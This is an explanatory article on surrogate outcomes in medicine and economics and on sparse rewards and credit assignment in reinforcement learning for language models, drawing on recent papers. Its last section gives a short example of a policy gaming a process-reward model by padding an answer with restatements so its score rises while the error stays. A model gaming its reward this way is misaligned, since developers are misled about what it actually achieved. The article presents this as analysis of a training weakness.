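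This is strong evidence against the surrogate because of how the patients were selected. Everyone in the randomized comparison had already responded to a drug, so they were the patients most likely to benefit if suppressing the beats protected people. A study that ended after the first stage would have recorded a 75% success rate. *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1992) reports that the investigators continued with moricizine in a second trial, but stopped that trial early too, after excess cardiac deaths in the first two weeks of treatment.

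*Outcome based subgroup analysis* re-examines a smaller trial of another heart drug, lorcainide, which shows how deaths can distort the surrogate itself. Six weeks after a suspected heart attack, 2 of the 24 patients still available for measurement on lorcainide had severe arrhythmias, compared with 13 of 34 on placebo. But 9 of the original 48 patients on lorcainide had died, compared with 1 of 47 on placebo. The arrhythmia comparison could not include patients who had died, so it left out those whom the drug had served worst. The trial's investigators nevertheless concluded that lorcainide was an effective anti-arrhythmic, adding that they had not designed the study to evaluate survival.

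### Combining several early measures

A single surrogate may miss one of the ways a treatment works, but a set of surrogates might capture most of them. Athey, Chetty, Imbens and Kang propose combining many early measures into one prediction of the late outcome, which they call a surrogate index. Their method uses two groups of people. For the experimental group, researchers know who received the treatment and have the early measures, but don't yet have the late outcome. For the observational group, they have the early measures and the late outcome, but need not know who received any treatment.

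1. In the observational group, fit a formula that predicts the late outcome from the early measures and from background characteristics such as age.
2. Apply the formula to everyone in the experimental group. Each person's predicted outcome is their surrogate index.
3. Subtract the average index of the untreated people from that of the treated people. The difference is the estimated long-run effect.

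Suppose a smaller class raises pupils' mathematics scores by four points and their reading scores by two. If older records link each mathematics point to a rise of 0.5 percentage points in the share of pupils who finish school, and each reading point to a rise of one percentage point, the estimated effect on that share is 4 × 0.5 + 2 × 1, or four percentage points. The weights come from the records, so researchers don't have to decide how much each score matters.

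The estimate is correct under three assumptions. Treatment in the experiment must be assigned at random, or as good as random once researchers adjust for background characteristics. The early measures together must satisfy Prentice's criterion. The same early measures must also predict the same late outcome in the experimental and observational samples, which Athey and colleagues call comparability.

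Athey and colleagues tested the method on a 1980s Californian job-training programme for welfare recipients, for which they had nine years of results. The experimental group was 5,445 people in Riverside, where access to the programme was random. The observational group was 13,725 people at three other sites. They set aside the long-run results from Riverside and tried to predict them from early records of employment, earnings and welfare payments. Over all 36 quarters, the programme raised the average employment rate by 6.4 percentage points. The table compares the index with a simpler method, which assumes that the average effect so far will continue.

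| Quarters of early data | Surrogate index (points) | Average effect so far (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 4.9 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 10.4 |
| 6 | 6.1 | 11.7 |
| 12 | 6.5 | 10.8 |
| 24 | 6.4 | 8.5 |

With six quarters of data, the index came within 0.3 points of the result measured over 36 quarters. The simpler method's estimate was nearly twice the true effect, because the programme's early gains faded. For earnings, six quarters of data gave an estimated gain of $239 a quarter, compared with a measured $249. Athey and colleagues also report that the index reduced the standard error, the usual measure of statistical uncertainty, by 35%. The error is smaller because the index leaves out later changes in employment that the early record does not predict.

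The match is somewhat less impressive than it looks. The long-run outcome is an average over all 36 quarters, including the six that the index uses, and those six contribute about 2 of the 6.4 points. Also, six quarters can be identified as the right number only because the long-run outcome was already known. Someone who had stopped after three would have estimated 4.2 points and could not have known that this was too low.

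With six quarters of data, Prentice's criterion passed, since being in the programme added almost nothing to the prediction of long-run employment. Comparability failed because long-run employment was about one percentage point lower in Riverside than elsewhere among people with the same early record. If comparability is not assumed, the data are consistent with any effect from −7.6 to +19.4 points. Athey and colleagues therefore recommend building a library of indices that have matched long-run results in several studies, which researchers could use to evaluate new training programmes.

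Medical statisticians judge surrogates with a related method. They collect past trials that measured both the surrogate and the outcome, and check whether treatments with a larger effect on the surrogate also had a larger effect on the outcome. This is more informative than a correlation between surrogate and outcome across patients, which would have held even with the toxic heart drug in the invented example. *Evaluation of Surrogate Endpoints Based on Meta-Analysis with Surrogate Indices* (2025) extends the method to surrogate indices, so researchers can test a combination of many early measures as a single surrogate.

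### Cancer drugs approved on early evidence

Since 1992, the US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) accelerated approval programme has let companies sell a drug for a serious disease if the drug improves a surrogate that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit to patients. The company must then run a confirmatory trial. Most of these approvals are for cancer drugs, and the usual surrogate is the response rate, which *An empirical analysis of overall survival in drug approvals* defines as the share of patients whose tumours shrink by at least 30%.

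The programme brings drugs to market about three years earlier, according to *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* (Tibau, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), which studied 102 approvals that the FDA later converted to regular ones. The trials behind the original approvals had a median of 143 patients, and 69% had no comparison group. Such small trials can be informative even without a comparison group because tumours seldom shrink by 30% on their own, whereas a trial of survival usually needs one to show how long patients would have lived without the drug.

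How often promising early results are confirmed depends partly on what counts as a benefit. Naci, Shahzad and colleagues (2025), in *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs*, followed 90 accelerated approvals from 2012 to 2020, each for using a drug against a particular cancer. By November 2024, trials had shown longer survival for 27 and no survival benefit for 30. For the other 33, the effect on survival was unknown, in some cases because the only trial had no comparison group or because too little time had passed. A survival benefit was proven for 30% of all the approvals, but for 47% of those whose effect on survival was known.

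In *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval*, Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff (2024) examined 46 accelerated approvals that were more than five years old and found that 20 (43%) had been shown to improve survival, quality of life or both. The FDA had converted 29 of the 46 to regular approval. According to RAPS (2024), a society for regulatory professionals, seven of those 29 drug uses improved both survival and quality of life, seven improved only survival, six improved only quality of life, and nine had shown neither benefit.

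Early approval can be worthwhile even with a success rate below half, since a few very good drugs can outweigh many useless ones. Naci and colleagues estimated what older Americans on Medicare, the public insurance programme, gained from getting the drugs early instead of waiting for confirmation. About 179,000 people received them during the early period and together gained some 76,000 years of life. Three approvals, one for melanoma and two for lung cancer, produced 68% of that gain. Medicare's extra spending came to $20.1 billion, or about $263,000 per year of life gained, well above the $100,000 to $150,000 that American analysts commonly treat as good value. The cost ranged from about $26,000 per year of life for melanoma drugs to $4.5 million for breast cancer drugs.

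The balance also depends on how long an ineffective drug stays on sale before a confirmatory trial shows that it doesn't work. Tibau and colleagues found that conversion to regular approval took a median of 2.8 years if the confirmatory trial was already running when the drug received accelerated approval, and 5.6 years if it was not. Drugs that prolonged survival also converted sooner, so a long wait for confirmation is a warning sign. Since December 2022, the FDA has been able to require that confirmatory trials be under way before accelerated approval. But it can instead grant regular approval on a surrogate from the start. RAPS's *Researchers concerned by underutilization of accelerated approval in oncology* reports that this removes the requirement for a confirmatory trial, and that nobody may ever find out whether the drug prolongs life.

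## How little a sparse reward tells

A surrogate gives a learner more results in the same time, but each result may still contain very little information. An agent can work on a program for hours and learn only that the tests failed.

Information theory measures such a result in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If a policy succeeds on a task with probability p, its pass rate, then learning whether a trial succeeded gives on average

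H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits. This quantity, the entropy, reaches its maximum of 1 at a pass rate of 50% and falls towards zero as success becomes very rare or nearly certain. A single rare success can carry more than one bit. At a pass rate of 1%, a success carries 6.6 bits, but 99 trials in 100 fail, and each of those expected failures carries only 0.014 bits, so the average is about 0.08.

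An attempt may run to thousands of words, but the policy wrote them, so without the reward they contain nothing new about how to do better. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) argues on these grounds that k attempts at a prompt provide at most k bits of useful information. An agent also sees error messages and other output while it works, which can contain far more than a bit. But GRPO uses that output only as context for the agent's next action and learns from the final score.

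In supervised learning, the learner sees the right answer and adjusts to make it more likely. If a question has only one right answer, seeing it gives the learner −log₂ p bits of information, where p is the pass rate. This amount grows as the pass rate falls.

| Pass rate | Bits from success or failure | Bits from seeing the answer | Average attempts per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.47 | 0.15 | 1.1 |
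| 50% | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 10% | 0.47 | 3.3 | 10 |
| 1% | 0.08 | 6.6 | 100 |
| 0.1% | 0.011 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 0.001% | 0.00018 | 16.6 | 100,000 |

A verdict carries more information than the answer when the chance of guessing correctly is above 50%, but it quickly becomes almost worthless as that chance falls below 50%. The last row roughly describes an untrained model guessing one token from a vocabulary of 100,000. Seeing the correct token would give the model about 90,000 times as much information as learning whether its guess was right.

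### Searching without hints

Suppose a lock has 20 switches, each with two positions, and opens only when all 20 are right. There are 2^20 (1,048,576) possible codes, and a learner told only whether the lock opened may have to try every one. If the lock instead clicks whenever a switch is in the right position, the learner can set the switches one at a time and needs at most 40 tries. It needs only 20 if it works out that when one position is wrong, the other must be right. The code contains 20 bits in both cases. Each try at the clicking lock gives one bit, while the first try at the lock that doesn't click gives about 0.00002 bits.

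The textbook *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) uses a similar lock to show why random exploration fails on long tasks. The only reward comes after H good actions in a row, and a single bad action puts it out of reach for the rest of the episode. A learner that picks actions at random succeeds with probability 2^−H, so it needs on the order of 2^H episodes to find the reward.

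A learner that can see which situation it is in can avoid this bound by recording which actions led to a dead end, returning to the furthest point it has reached and trying something new there. The textbook shows that the number of episodes such strategies need grows only polynomially with the number of steps, situations and actions. This is why the 20-step task described earlier, in which a wrong action ended the episode at once, was easy to search step by step.

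If the learner sees nothing until the end, no strategy will speed up its search. *When Is Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning Not Scary?* (2022) describes a lock that looks the same at every step until the last. With A actions per step and m steps, the problem is equivalent to a bandit with A^(m−1) arms. Each arm is a complete sequence of actions, and the learner learns nothing about the others by trying one.

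### How much information language models get

Language models learn in both ways. During pretraining, a model predicts each token of a text and then receives the actual one. During reinforcement learning, it may write a very long answer before receiving a single score. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, estimated the difference in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025).

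For pretraining, Ord starts from an upper limit of 16 bits per token, the amount needed to pick one token from a vocabulary of about 50,000 to 100,000. A trained model can already predict much of the text, so he lowers his estimate to about 3 bits per token for most of training. As a check, he divides the storage capacity of GPT-4's weights, which he estimates at 3 × 10^13 bits, by its roughly 10^13 tokens of training text, and also gets 3.

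For reinforcement learning, Ord assumes that each episode provides at most one bit of information. DeepSeek-R1, an early reasoning model, used about 12,000 tokens per problem on a mathematics competition, and a later version used 23,000. An episode of 10,000 tokens would give at most 0.0001 bits per token. For software tasks that take people an hour or more, Ord guesses a million tokens per episode, which would give at most a millionth of a bit per token. Dividing 3 bits per token by these figures gives ratios of 30,000 and 3 million. Ord gives a looser range, a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000 per hour of training. AI companies seldom publish the length of their training episodes, so the inputs are partly guesswork.

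Ord notes that his figures are upper bounds, and that a model may learn much less from either kind of training. He adds that scores for partial success could carry more than one bit, and that some bits are more useful than others. Whether an attempt succeeded nearly always matters for the task, while the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board rarely does. He suspects that the shortage of information limits breadth more than depth, so that reinforcement learning can make a model excellent at the tasks it practises but will not bring the many unplanned abilities that came with pretraining.

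The estimate can overstate how much information reinforcement learning gets from an episode. Ord notes that an episode gives a full bit only at a pass rate of 50%, and a model may start far below that. Scaling laws suggest that every tenfold rise in the pass rate takes about the same amount of computing. If so, a model that goes from one success in 100,000 attempts to one in ten must pay for four such rises, while each result carries less than half a bit. Its updates are also erratic while successes are rare, because most batches contain none and a lone success pushes the policy strongly towards whatever that attempt happened to do.

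Ord's follow-up, *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, compares two charts that OpenAI published for its reasoning model o1. He calculated that raising a score on a mathematics competition from 20% to 80% takes 100 times more computing when the model answers questions, or 10,000 times more during reinforcement learning. He considers this consistent with his information estimate. The research organisation Epoch AI replied in *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) that the charts contain few points and that OpenAI had removed the numbers from the axis. It also cited a smaller-scale study in which a better algorithm more than doubled the slope of plain GRPO. If changing the algorithm can change the slope that much while each episode still ends in the same kind of score, the slope does not measure the information in the score.

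### Why a few bits can go a long way

Reinforcement learning often improves language models a great deal within tens to thousands of updates, although from these figures alone one would expect it to barely work. In *Explore More, Drift Less*, Pu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on AppWorld, a benchmark in which an agent writes and runs code to carry out everyday tasks in simulated apps. An episode takes dozens of turns, and the agent scores 1 if its work passes every test at the end and 0 otherwise. After 90 updates, the model completed 79.5% of the standard test tasks, up from 22.8%. Training used about 259,000 episodes, so the rewards contained at most 259,000 bits, or some 32 kilobytes.

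One explanation is that the reward's bits concern exactly what the developers want, whereas most of the bits in pretraining help the model predict wording and only a small part bear on any given task. Pretraining has also taught the model to read, write code and follow instructions, so the rewards only have to make it use those abilities more reliably. A model that had to learn English from success and failure alone would not have this advantage.

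If a model can learn from little information, a small change to the model should be able to hold it. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) tests this by freezing the original weights and training a much smaller set of added ones. In Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*, reinforcement learning on about 10,000 mathematics problems, with 32 attempts at each, provided at most 320,000 bits. The smallest standard LoRA, with 3 million parameters, performed as well as training the full model.

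Morris and colleagues trained only 13 parameters of a model with seven billion. Reinforcement learning raised its score on school mathematics problems from 76% to 91%, while supervised training with the same 13 parameters reached 83%. Part of this gain may be due to format, because the paper also reports 88.2% for the untrained model on the same benchmark in a different set-up. But 13 numbers cannot hold much new mathematics, so the model must have had most of the ability already.

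Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, derive how much the starting model matters for a simplified class of language models. Their measure, the coverage coefficient, is the largest ratio of the best policy's probability for an answer to the base model's probability for the same answer. If the best policy nearly always writes a certain proof and the base model writes it once in a million attempts, the coefficient is about a million. They prove that any algorithm in their framework must generate at least on the order of that many answers, unless the training objective keeps the policy so close to the base model that it could not move that far anyway. Choosing carefully which answers to check can greatly reduce how many verdicts the learner needs, but not how many answers it must generate.

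Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, trained the same small LoRA on three-digit addition, once with supervised learning and once with GRPO. Both versions reached about 94% accuracy or more, but the supervised version stored about 193 bits specific to its 2,000 training examples, and the GRPO version stored about 57. GRPO could store some of the answers because the model already produced most of them correctly, and rewarding a correct answer makes that whole answer more likely.

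The result was very different for answers the model rarely produced. In another task, Tan and colleagues planted secret two-digit codes that the model could learn only from its training. Supervised learning stored 92% of the information in the codes and GRPO stored none. Even when a code appeared 64 times in the training data, at most ten of the 1,536 answers generated for it during GRPO were right. A person would know the code after one confirmed guess, but GRPO only made that guess slightly more likely, so it extracted much less information than the reward contained.

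Reinforcement learning thus struggles to teach a model what it almost never does because the reward supplies so few bits, but it can quickly improve what the model sometimes does because the starting point is strong. Nobody in this debate has measured how many of the 3 bits per token in pretraining help with a particular task, or how many bits separate a base model from a skilled one. Tan and colleagues counted stored examples, which does not measure skill. Without those two figures, we cannot convert a millionfold difference between ceilings into a difference in learning speed.

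### Choosing tasks of the right difficulty

The simplest remedy is to pick tasks that the policy solves about half the time. A curriculum does this by moving to harder tasks as the learner improves. Self-play does it automatically, because an opponent of equal strength wins about as often as the learner.

If n attempts are independent, the probability that a GRPO group mixes successes and failures, and so teaches the policy something, is

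1 − p^n − (1 − p)^n

With eight independent attempts at a task, the chance of getting both a success and a failure is 99% at a pass rate of 50% but only 34% at a pass rate of 5%. With 32 attempts, the chance at a 5% pass rate rises to 81%. At a pass rate of 1%, it would take about 160 attempts to reach 80%.

Pu and colleagues used groups of 32 attempts and kept the hardest tasks, which some earlier developers had dropped as harmful. After about ten updates, no group failed on every attempt. Later, most groups passed on every attempt, but the hardest tasks kept producing mixed results long after the easy ones had stopped. Removing those hardest tasks lowered the final score by 6 points. Cutting the groups to eight attempts lowered it by 16.4 points, but that run also had a quarter as many episodes, so group size may not explain the whole loss. Each comparison rests on a single run.

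### Partial credit and reward shaping

Partial credit can provide more information about an attempt without changing the task's difficulty. If a program is run on 50 tests and its score is the number it passes, there are 51 possible scores, which can carry up to 5.7 bits. A list of which tests passed can carry up to 50 bits. The actual amount is smaller because tests often pass or fail together.

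A learner may collect the partial reward and never reach the goal. *Kinematic State Abstraction and Provably Efficient Rich-Observation Reinforcement Learning* (2019) includes this problem in a combination lock task with a horizon of 100 steps and ten actions, where random play finds the best reward with probability 10^−100. A smaller reward is easy to collect along the way, but taking it rules out the best reward for that episode.

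In the AppWorld experiment, replacing the all-or-nothing score with the fraction of tests passed lowered the final result by 1.8 points. Each setting was run only once, so the difference could be due to chance. Pu and colleagues tried partial credit only with groups of 32, where mixed results were already common. It might help more with groups of eight, where many hard tasks would otherwise provide no learning signal.

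Reward shaping adds extra rewards during an episode to guide the learner. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed in 1999 how to do this without changing which policy is best. The designer chooses a potential Φ(s), a number for each situation s that is higher in more promising situations. Whenever the learner moves from s to s′, it receives an additional reward of

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

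where γ is the discount factor, a number up to 1 that sets how much later rewards count. Over an episode, the potential of every intermediate situation appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and these cancel. If the potential is zero at the end, the discounted bonuses always add up to −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting situation. Every policy that starts there receives the same total bonus, so their ranking stays the same.

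Ng and colleagues describe a learner that had to ride a simulated bicycle to a destination. It received a bonus for moving closer but no penalty for moving away, and it learned to ride in small circles near the start. With a potential equal to minus the distance to the destination and γ = 1, each metre towards the destination would add 1 to the reward and each metre away would subtract 1, so a full circle would earn nothing.

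Shaping keeps the best policy the same, but it speeds up learning only if the potential is a good guide. The ideal potential is the value function of the best policy, which would let a learner choose well by looking one step ahead, but a designer who had that function would already have solved the task. In GRPO, all answers in a group start from the same prompt, so if the developer adds the bonuses into one final score, every answer's score shifts by the same −Φ(s₀). Subtracting the group mean removes this shift and leaves the advantages unchanged. Shaping of this kind can therefore help only if the training method gives different credit to different steps.

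### Learning from failures by changing the goal

If a robot arm tries to push a block to one spot and pushes it to another, a learner can still use the attempt to learn how to reach the second spot. Hindsight relabelling stores the episode again with the second spot as its goal and marks it as a success. Marcin Andrychowicz and colleagues introduced the method in 2017 as hindsight experience replay. They tested it on a task in which a learner flips bits one at a time to match a target string and receives a reward only for a complete match. The learner could solve the task for strings of up to 13 bits without relabelling and up to 50 bits with it.

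The method works when the learner knows the goal in advance and reaching one goal teaches it something about reaching others. It would not open the lock with 20 switches, because a learner could practise setting the switches to any code and still not know which code was right. With language models, it is often hard to say what a failed attempt achieved. A program that fails its specification may satisfy a different one, but someone has to write that specification down, and a faulty proof may not prove anything.

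Relabelled episodes resemble stale ones because the policy might never have taken those actions if it had been given the new goal. Hindsight experience replay relies on learning methods that can use such data freely, which plain GRPO cannot do.

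## Which action earned the result

Even a reward that carries plenty of information can leave a learner unsure which of its actions earned it. Marvin Minsky called this the credit assignment problem in *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence* (1961). A game-playing program makes a vast number of decisions before it wins or loses, and Minsky asked how to divide the credit among them. Richard Sutton's doctoral thesis, *Temporal Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning* (1984), addressed the problem of determining which of many earlier actions mattered.

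The difficulty of identifying which action led to a result depends on how many actions could have caused it, regardless of how long the result took to arrive. Two programs can play a game of chess in a second, but finding the loser's mistake still means searching through forty moves. A doctor who gives one injection and learns two years later whether it worked faces a long latency but has only one action to credit.

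### What extra actions cost

Suppose an episode has 100 steps, and each adds an independent random amount with variance 1 to the return, the total reward of the episode. At one step, the better of two actions adds 1 unit more than the other. A learner that sees only the return has to detect this difference against a variance of 100, rather than the variance of 1 it would face if it could see that step's reward alone. Averaging over n trials divides the variance by n, so the learner needs 100 times as many trials to get the same precision from the return. However, it can use the same trials to judge all 100 steps if it varies its actions at each step independently.

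*From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of 69 papers on credit assignment in language models, gives a similar factor for an agent that takes 100 turns and then passes or fails. Zhang later cautions that the length of the episode alone doesn't imply any such multiplier. The variance of a pass-or-fail score can't exceed 0.25, however long the episode. An action that decides the outcome is easy to detect even in a long episode, but a single action may have very little effect on the score. If the right choice raises the chance of success from 50% to 51%, the learner needs about 2,500 trials to reduce the standard error of its average score to one percentage point, the size of the effect.

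### From whole returns to predictions

The simplest solution is to credit every action with the whole return and rely on averaging. This is a Monte Carlo policy gradient.

1. Play an episode and record the actions and the return R.
2. Subtract a baseline b, usually the average return.
3. If the difference is positive, make every action in the episode more likely in the situation where it occurred. If it is negative, make them all less likely.

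In symbols, the policy's weights move in the direction

Σ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) × (R − b)

where the sum runs over all steps, π(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability that the policy gives to action aₜ in situation sₜ, and ∇ log π is the change in the weights that raises this probability fastest. Useful actions occur more often in episodes with high returns, while the pushes on irrelevant actions cancel over many episodes. If two episodes return 99 and 101, a learner without a baseline reinforces both almost equally. With a baseline of 100, it reinforces one and discourages the other. A baseline that doesn't depend on the action leaves the average direction of the update unchanged, and a good one makes the update much less noisy. GRPO is a method of this kind, with the group mean as its baseline.

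An action can't affect rewards that came before it, so the learner can leave those out. In the 100-step example this removes about half the noise on average, but it removes none when an episode's only reward comes at the end.

A value function, V(s), can remove much more. It predicts the return from situation s onwards under the current policy, so the learner can judge an action by how the prediction changes. If a move cuts a chess player's chance of winning from 60% to 45%, its credit is −0.15, even if the opponent later blunders and the player wins.

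Temporal-difference (TD) learning trains the value function from the same kind of change. After each step, the learner computes the TD error,

δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

where rₜ is the reward at that step and γ is the discount factor. It then adds a small fraction of this error to V(sₜ). Each prediction therefore learns from the next prediction instead of the final result. In the 100-step example, a TD error contains the noise of one step, with variance 1, instead of the noise of all 100.

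However, the next prediction may be wrong, and the learner then copies its error. This is bias, and more trials don't remove it while the next prediction stays wrong. Rewards also take many trials to affect the predictions for early situations. If every prediction starts at zero and the only reward comes after 100 steps, the first success changes only the value of the last situation. The second success also changes the value of the one before it, and the value of the first situation doesn't change until the hundredth success.

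Eligibility traces speed this up. When the learner visits a situation, it gives that situation a trace of 1, and it multiplies the trace by γλ at every later step, where λ is a number from 0 to 1. Each TD error then updates all earlier situations in proportion to their traces. With λ = 0, only the latest situation changes, as in plain TD learning. With λ = 1, the final result reaches every step in full, as in Monte Carlo learning. PPO applies the same idea to actions, in a formula called generalized advantage estimation:

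Aₜ = δₜ + γλδₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …

The table shows how λ affects the credit for the first action in the 100-step example, with γ = 1. The last column gives how much of a reward arriving 50 steps later is credited to that action if the value function has not yet learned to predict the reward.

| λ | Variance of the credit | Share of the later reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0% |
| 0.9 | 5.3 | 0.5% |
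| 0.99 | 43.5 | 61% |
| 1 | 100 | 100% |

A low λ is the better choice once the value function is accurate. Until then it gives precise credit for the wrong things.

### Moving the reward to its cause

*RUDDER* (2018) tried to remove the delay altogether. The method trains a network that reads sequences to predict the return from the part of the episode played so far. It then pays each step the change in that prediction:

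cₜ = (prediction after t steps) − (prediction after t − 1 steps)

Suppose an agent picks up a key at step 3 and uses it to open a treasure room at step 90. Once the network has seen enough episodes, its prediction jumps at step 3, and most of the reward moves to that step. As with shaping bonuses, the intermediate terms cancel, so the redistributed rewards add up to the final prediction minus the initial one.

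In the paper's comparison, with a delay of 10, Monte Carlo learning took about three times as long as RUDDER, and Q-learning, a TD method, took about 19 times as long. At a delay of 35, the ratios were about 13 and 100, though RUDDER's learning time hardly changed. *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023) describes several successors to RUDDER. One fits a reward to every step so that the rewards in each episode add up to its return, while another divides the return equally among all steps.

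A step can raise the predicted result without causing the result. If the agent looks down a corridor and sees that the treasure room is already open, the prediction jumps, so the act of looking gets the credit.

Zhang shows that past episodes may not even be enough to tell whether an action helped or hurt. Suppose an agent presses a button exactly when some hidden condition holds, and succeeds every time. Perhaps pressing is always safe, and the agent would have failed if it had not pressed when the condition held. Or perhaps not pressing is always safe, and the agent would have failed if it had pressed at any other time. The records are identical in both cases, though pressing is the better habit in the first and the worse one in the second. A learner can find out which case holds by returning to the same situation and trying the other action.

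### Why value networks disappoint in language models

GRPO credits every token of an answer equally, so a false start that the model later corrected gets as much credit as the step that solved the problem. *Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) calls this coarse and proposes giving more of the advantage to tokens that have more influence on the final answer.

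Giving a whole episode a single score is a bigger problem when episodes are longer. Zhang estimates that an answer to a school mathematics problem takes 200 to 800 tokens, while a software agent's episode takes 100,000 to 500,000 tokens over 20 to 100 or more turns. If one wrong command at turn 3 makes the episode fail, dozens of sound actions after it can receive the same penalty. In one set of experiments Zhang cites, agents trained on a single score per episode ended up repeating the same safe actions.

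PPO's value network should in principle prevent this, yet methods without one often do just as well. To investigate why, Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *VinePPO*, trained models with 1.1 billion and 7 billion parameters on mathematics problems. They measured the true value of a partial solution by having the model finish it 256 times and counting the correct answers. They then tested whether the value network could pick the best of five possible next steps. When the larger model was trained on competition problems, the network did little better than chance (20%) for most of the training.

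The network looked well trained by the usual measure, since its predictions accounted for 70% to 90% of the variation in results. But much of that variation probably comes from some problems being harder than others. A network can learn to recognise hard problems without being able to tell a good next step from a bad one, and only the second ability helps with credit assignment.

VinePPO replaces the value network with fresh attempts. At each step of a solution, the model writes nine continuations, and the share that reach the right answer is the estimated value. If three of nine succeed before a step and eight of nine after it, the step's credit is 5/9, or about +0.56. Nine continuations give only a rough estimate, but the errors are random and average out over many updates, whereas the network's errors were systematic. Kazemnejad and colleagues also found that most steps barely change the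 chance of success, so a method that rewards all steps equally mostly reinforces steps that made little difference.

Generating the extra continuations made each VinePPO update up to twice as slow for the larger model and up to five times as slow for the smaller one. VinePPO still reached PPO's best accuracy in about two thirds of the time PPO took on the larger model and one third on the smaller. This is good evidence that poor credit assignment was limiting PPO, because the two methods differed only in how they estimated values, and Kazemnejad and colleagues had tuned the other settings for PPO. VinePPO also beat GRPO with the same number of training episodes, though that count excludes the extra continuations.

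Traces can also work without a value network. *GRPO-λ* (2025) adds them to GRPO with λ = 0.99. One token-weighting scheme raised the average score on five mathematics benchmarks in three of four training set-ups, in one case from 12.6% to 22.2%, and barely changed it in the fourth. Another scheme raised the average in two set-ups and lowered it in two. Some developers have gone back to value functions, and *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) gives VAPO as an example.

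### Credit for single turns

VinePPO depends on being able to restart from any point. A language model can resume a half-written proof by rereading it, but an agent can't unsend an email. Zhang notes that even in a sandbox, resetting the environment can take seconds to minutes.

*Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (Feng, Xue and colleagues, 2025) avoids restarts by finding situations that several attempts happened to share. Its method, GiGPO, runs eight episodes of the same task from the same starting point and computes the usual GRPO advantage for each episode. It then groups the actions that agents took in identical situations and compares what followed, which gives each action a second advantage. An action's final advantage is the sum of the two.

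Suppose two shopping agents reach the same page of search results. The first clicks the wrong item, goes back, clicks the right one and buys it. The second clicks through to the next page and never finds the item. With a reward of 1 for the purchase and a discount factor of 0.95 per step, the right click has a discounted return of 0.95, the wrong click 0.86 and the next-page click 0. Their average is 0.60, so the step-level advantages are +0.35, +0.26 and −0.60. The wrong click gets positive credit because the agent recovered from it, but less than the right click, whereas plain GRPO would give both the same advantage.

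Feng and colleagues tested the method on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, and WebShop, a simulated online shop. The table gives success rates for models with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters, averaged over three training runs. The GiGPO row shows results for the version that does not divide by the standard deviation.

| Method | ALFWorld, 1.5B | ALFWorld, 7B | WebShop, 1.5B | WebShop, 7B |
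|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with value network | 54.4% | 80.4% | 51.5% | 68.7% |
| GRPO | 72.8% | 77.6% | 56.8% | 66.1% |
| GiGPO | 86.1% | 90.2% | 67.4% | 75.2% |

The extra calculations added about half a second to an update that otherwise took roughly six minutes. Removing either part of the advantage made the results clearly worse. PPO, which uses a value network, did badly with the small model. With the large model it did slightly better than GRPO, but the difference is within the variation between runs. All methods shared the same settings, which may not have suited PPO.

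GiGPO relies on situations recurring. In ALFWorld, more than 65% of them did, partly because untrained agents loop. If no situation recurs, GiGPO reduces to GRPO. Matches can also mislead. *Matched-Context Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (2026) points out that the same description of a situation may conceal different remaining problems. For example, the best action on a search page may depend on whether the agent has two steps left or twelve. *GAGPO* (2026) changes only GiGPO's credit mechanism and reports less variable advantages and smoother updates on ALFWorld.

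The gains seem to be smaller when an episode is a single answer. *ForkGRPO* (2026) combines branching with finer credit assignment for diffusion language models, which fill in a text in several passes instead of writing it from left to right. It improved on its baseline by only 0.4 to 1.2 percentage points on four mathematics and coding benchmarks. This would fit the theory, because a single answer has fewer decisions to separate, but the two papers used different models and tasks.

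Many of the individual gains in this literature are hard to trust because few papers report repeated training runs. Of those Zhang audited, only 1 of 15 on reasoning and 9 of 27 on agents did. Developers would most want to know whether a fixed computing budget is better used on more episodes with crude credit or fewer with precise credit, but Zhang found no systematic answer. Zhang guesses that precise credit becomes the better choice as episodes get longer.

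### Process rewards

A developer can also score the intermediate steps with process rewards. Zhang treats these as a form of credit assignment because they divide the final result among the steps. In mathematics, one common approach is to have the model continue from each step several times and label the step correct if enough of the continuations succeed. The developer then trains a second model to predict these labels. This avoids generating new continuations during reinforcement learning, but it again relies on a learned predictor, which has the weakness that Kazemnejad and colleagues found in value networks.

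A policy can also exploit the predictor. Suppose three steps score 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, the last because it contains an error. Adding ten harmless restatements of the problem, each scoring 0.9, raises the sum from 1.9 to 10.9 and leaves the error in place. PURE, a method that Zhang describes, uses the lowest score among the remaining steps instead of the sum, so padding doesn't raise the reward. However, a wrong step that the predictor rates highly still goes unpenalized. DeepSeek's report on R1 lists process rewards among the company's unsuccessful attempts.

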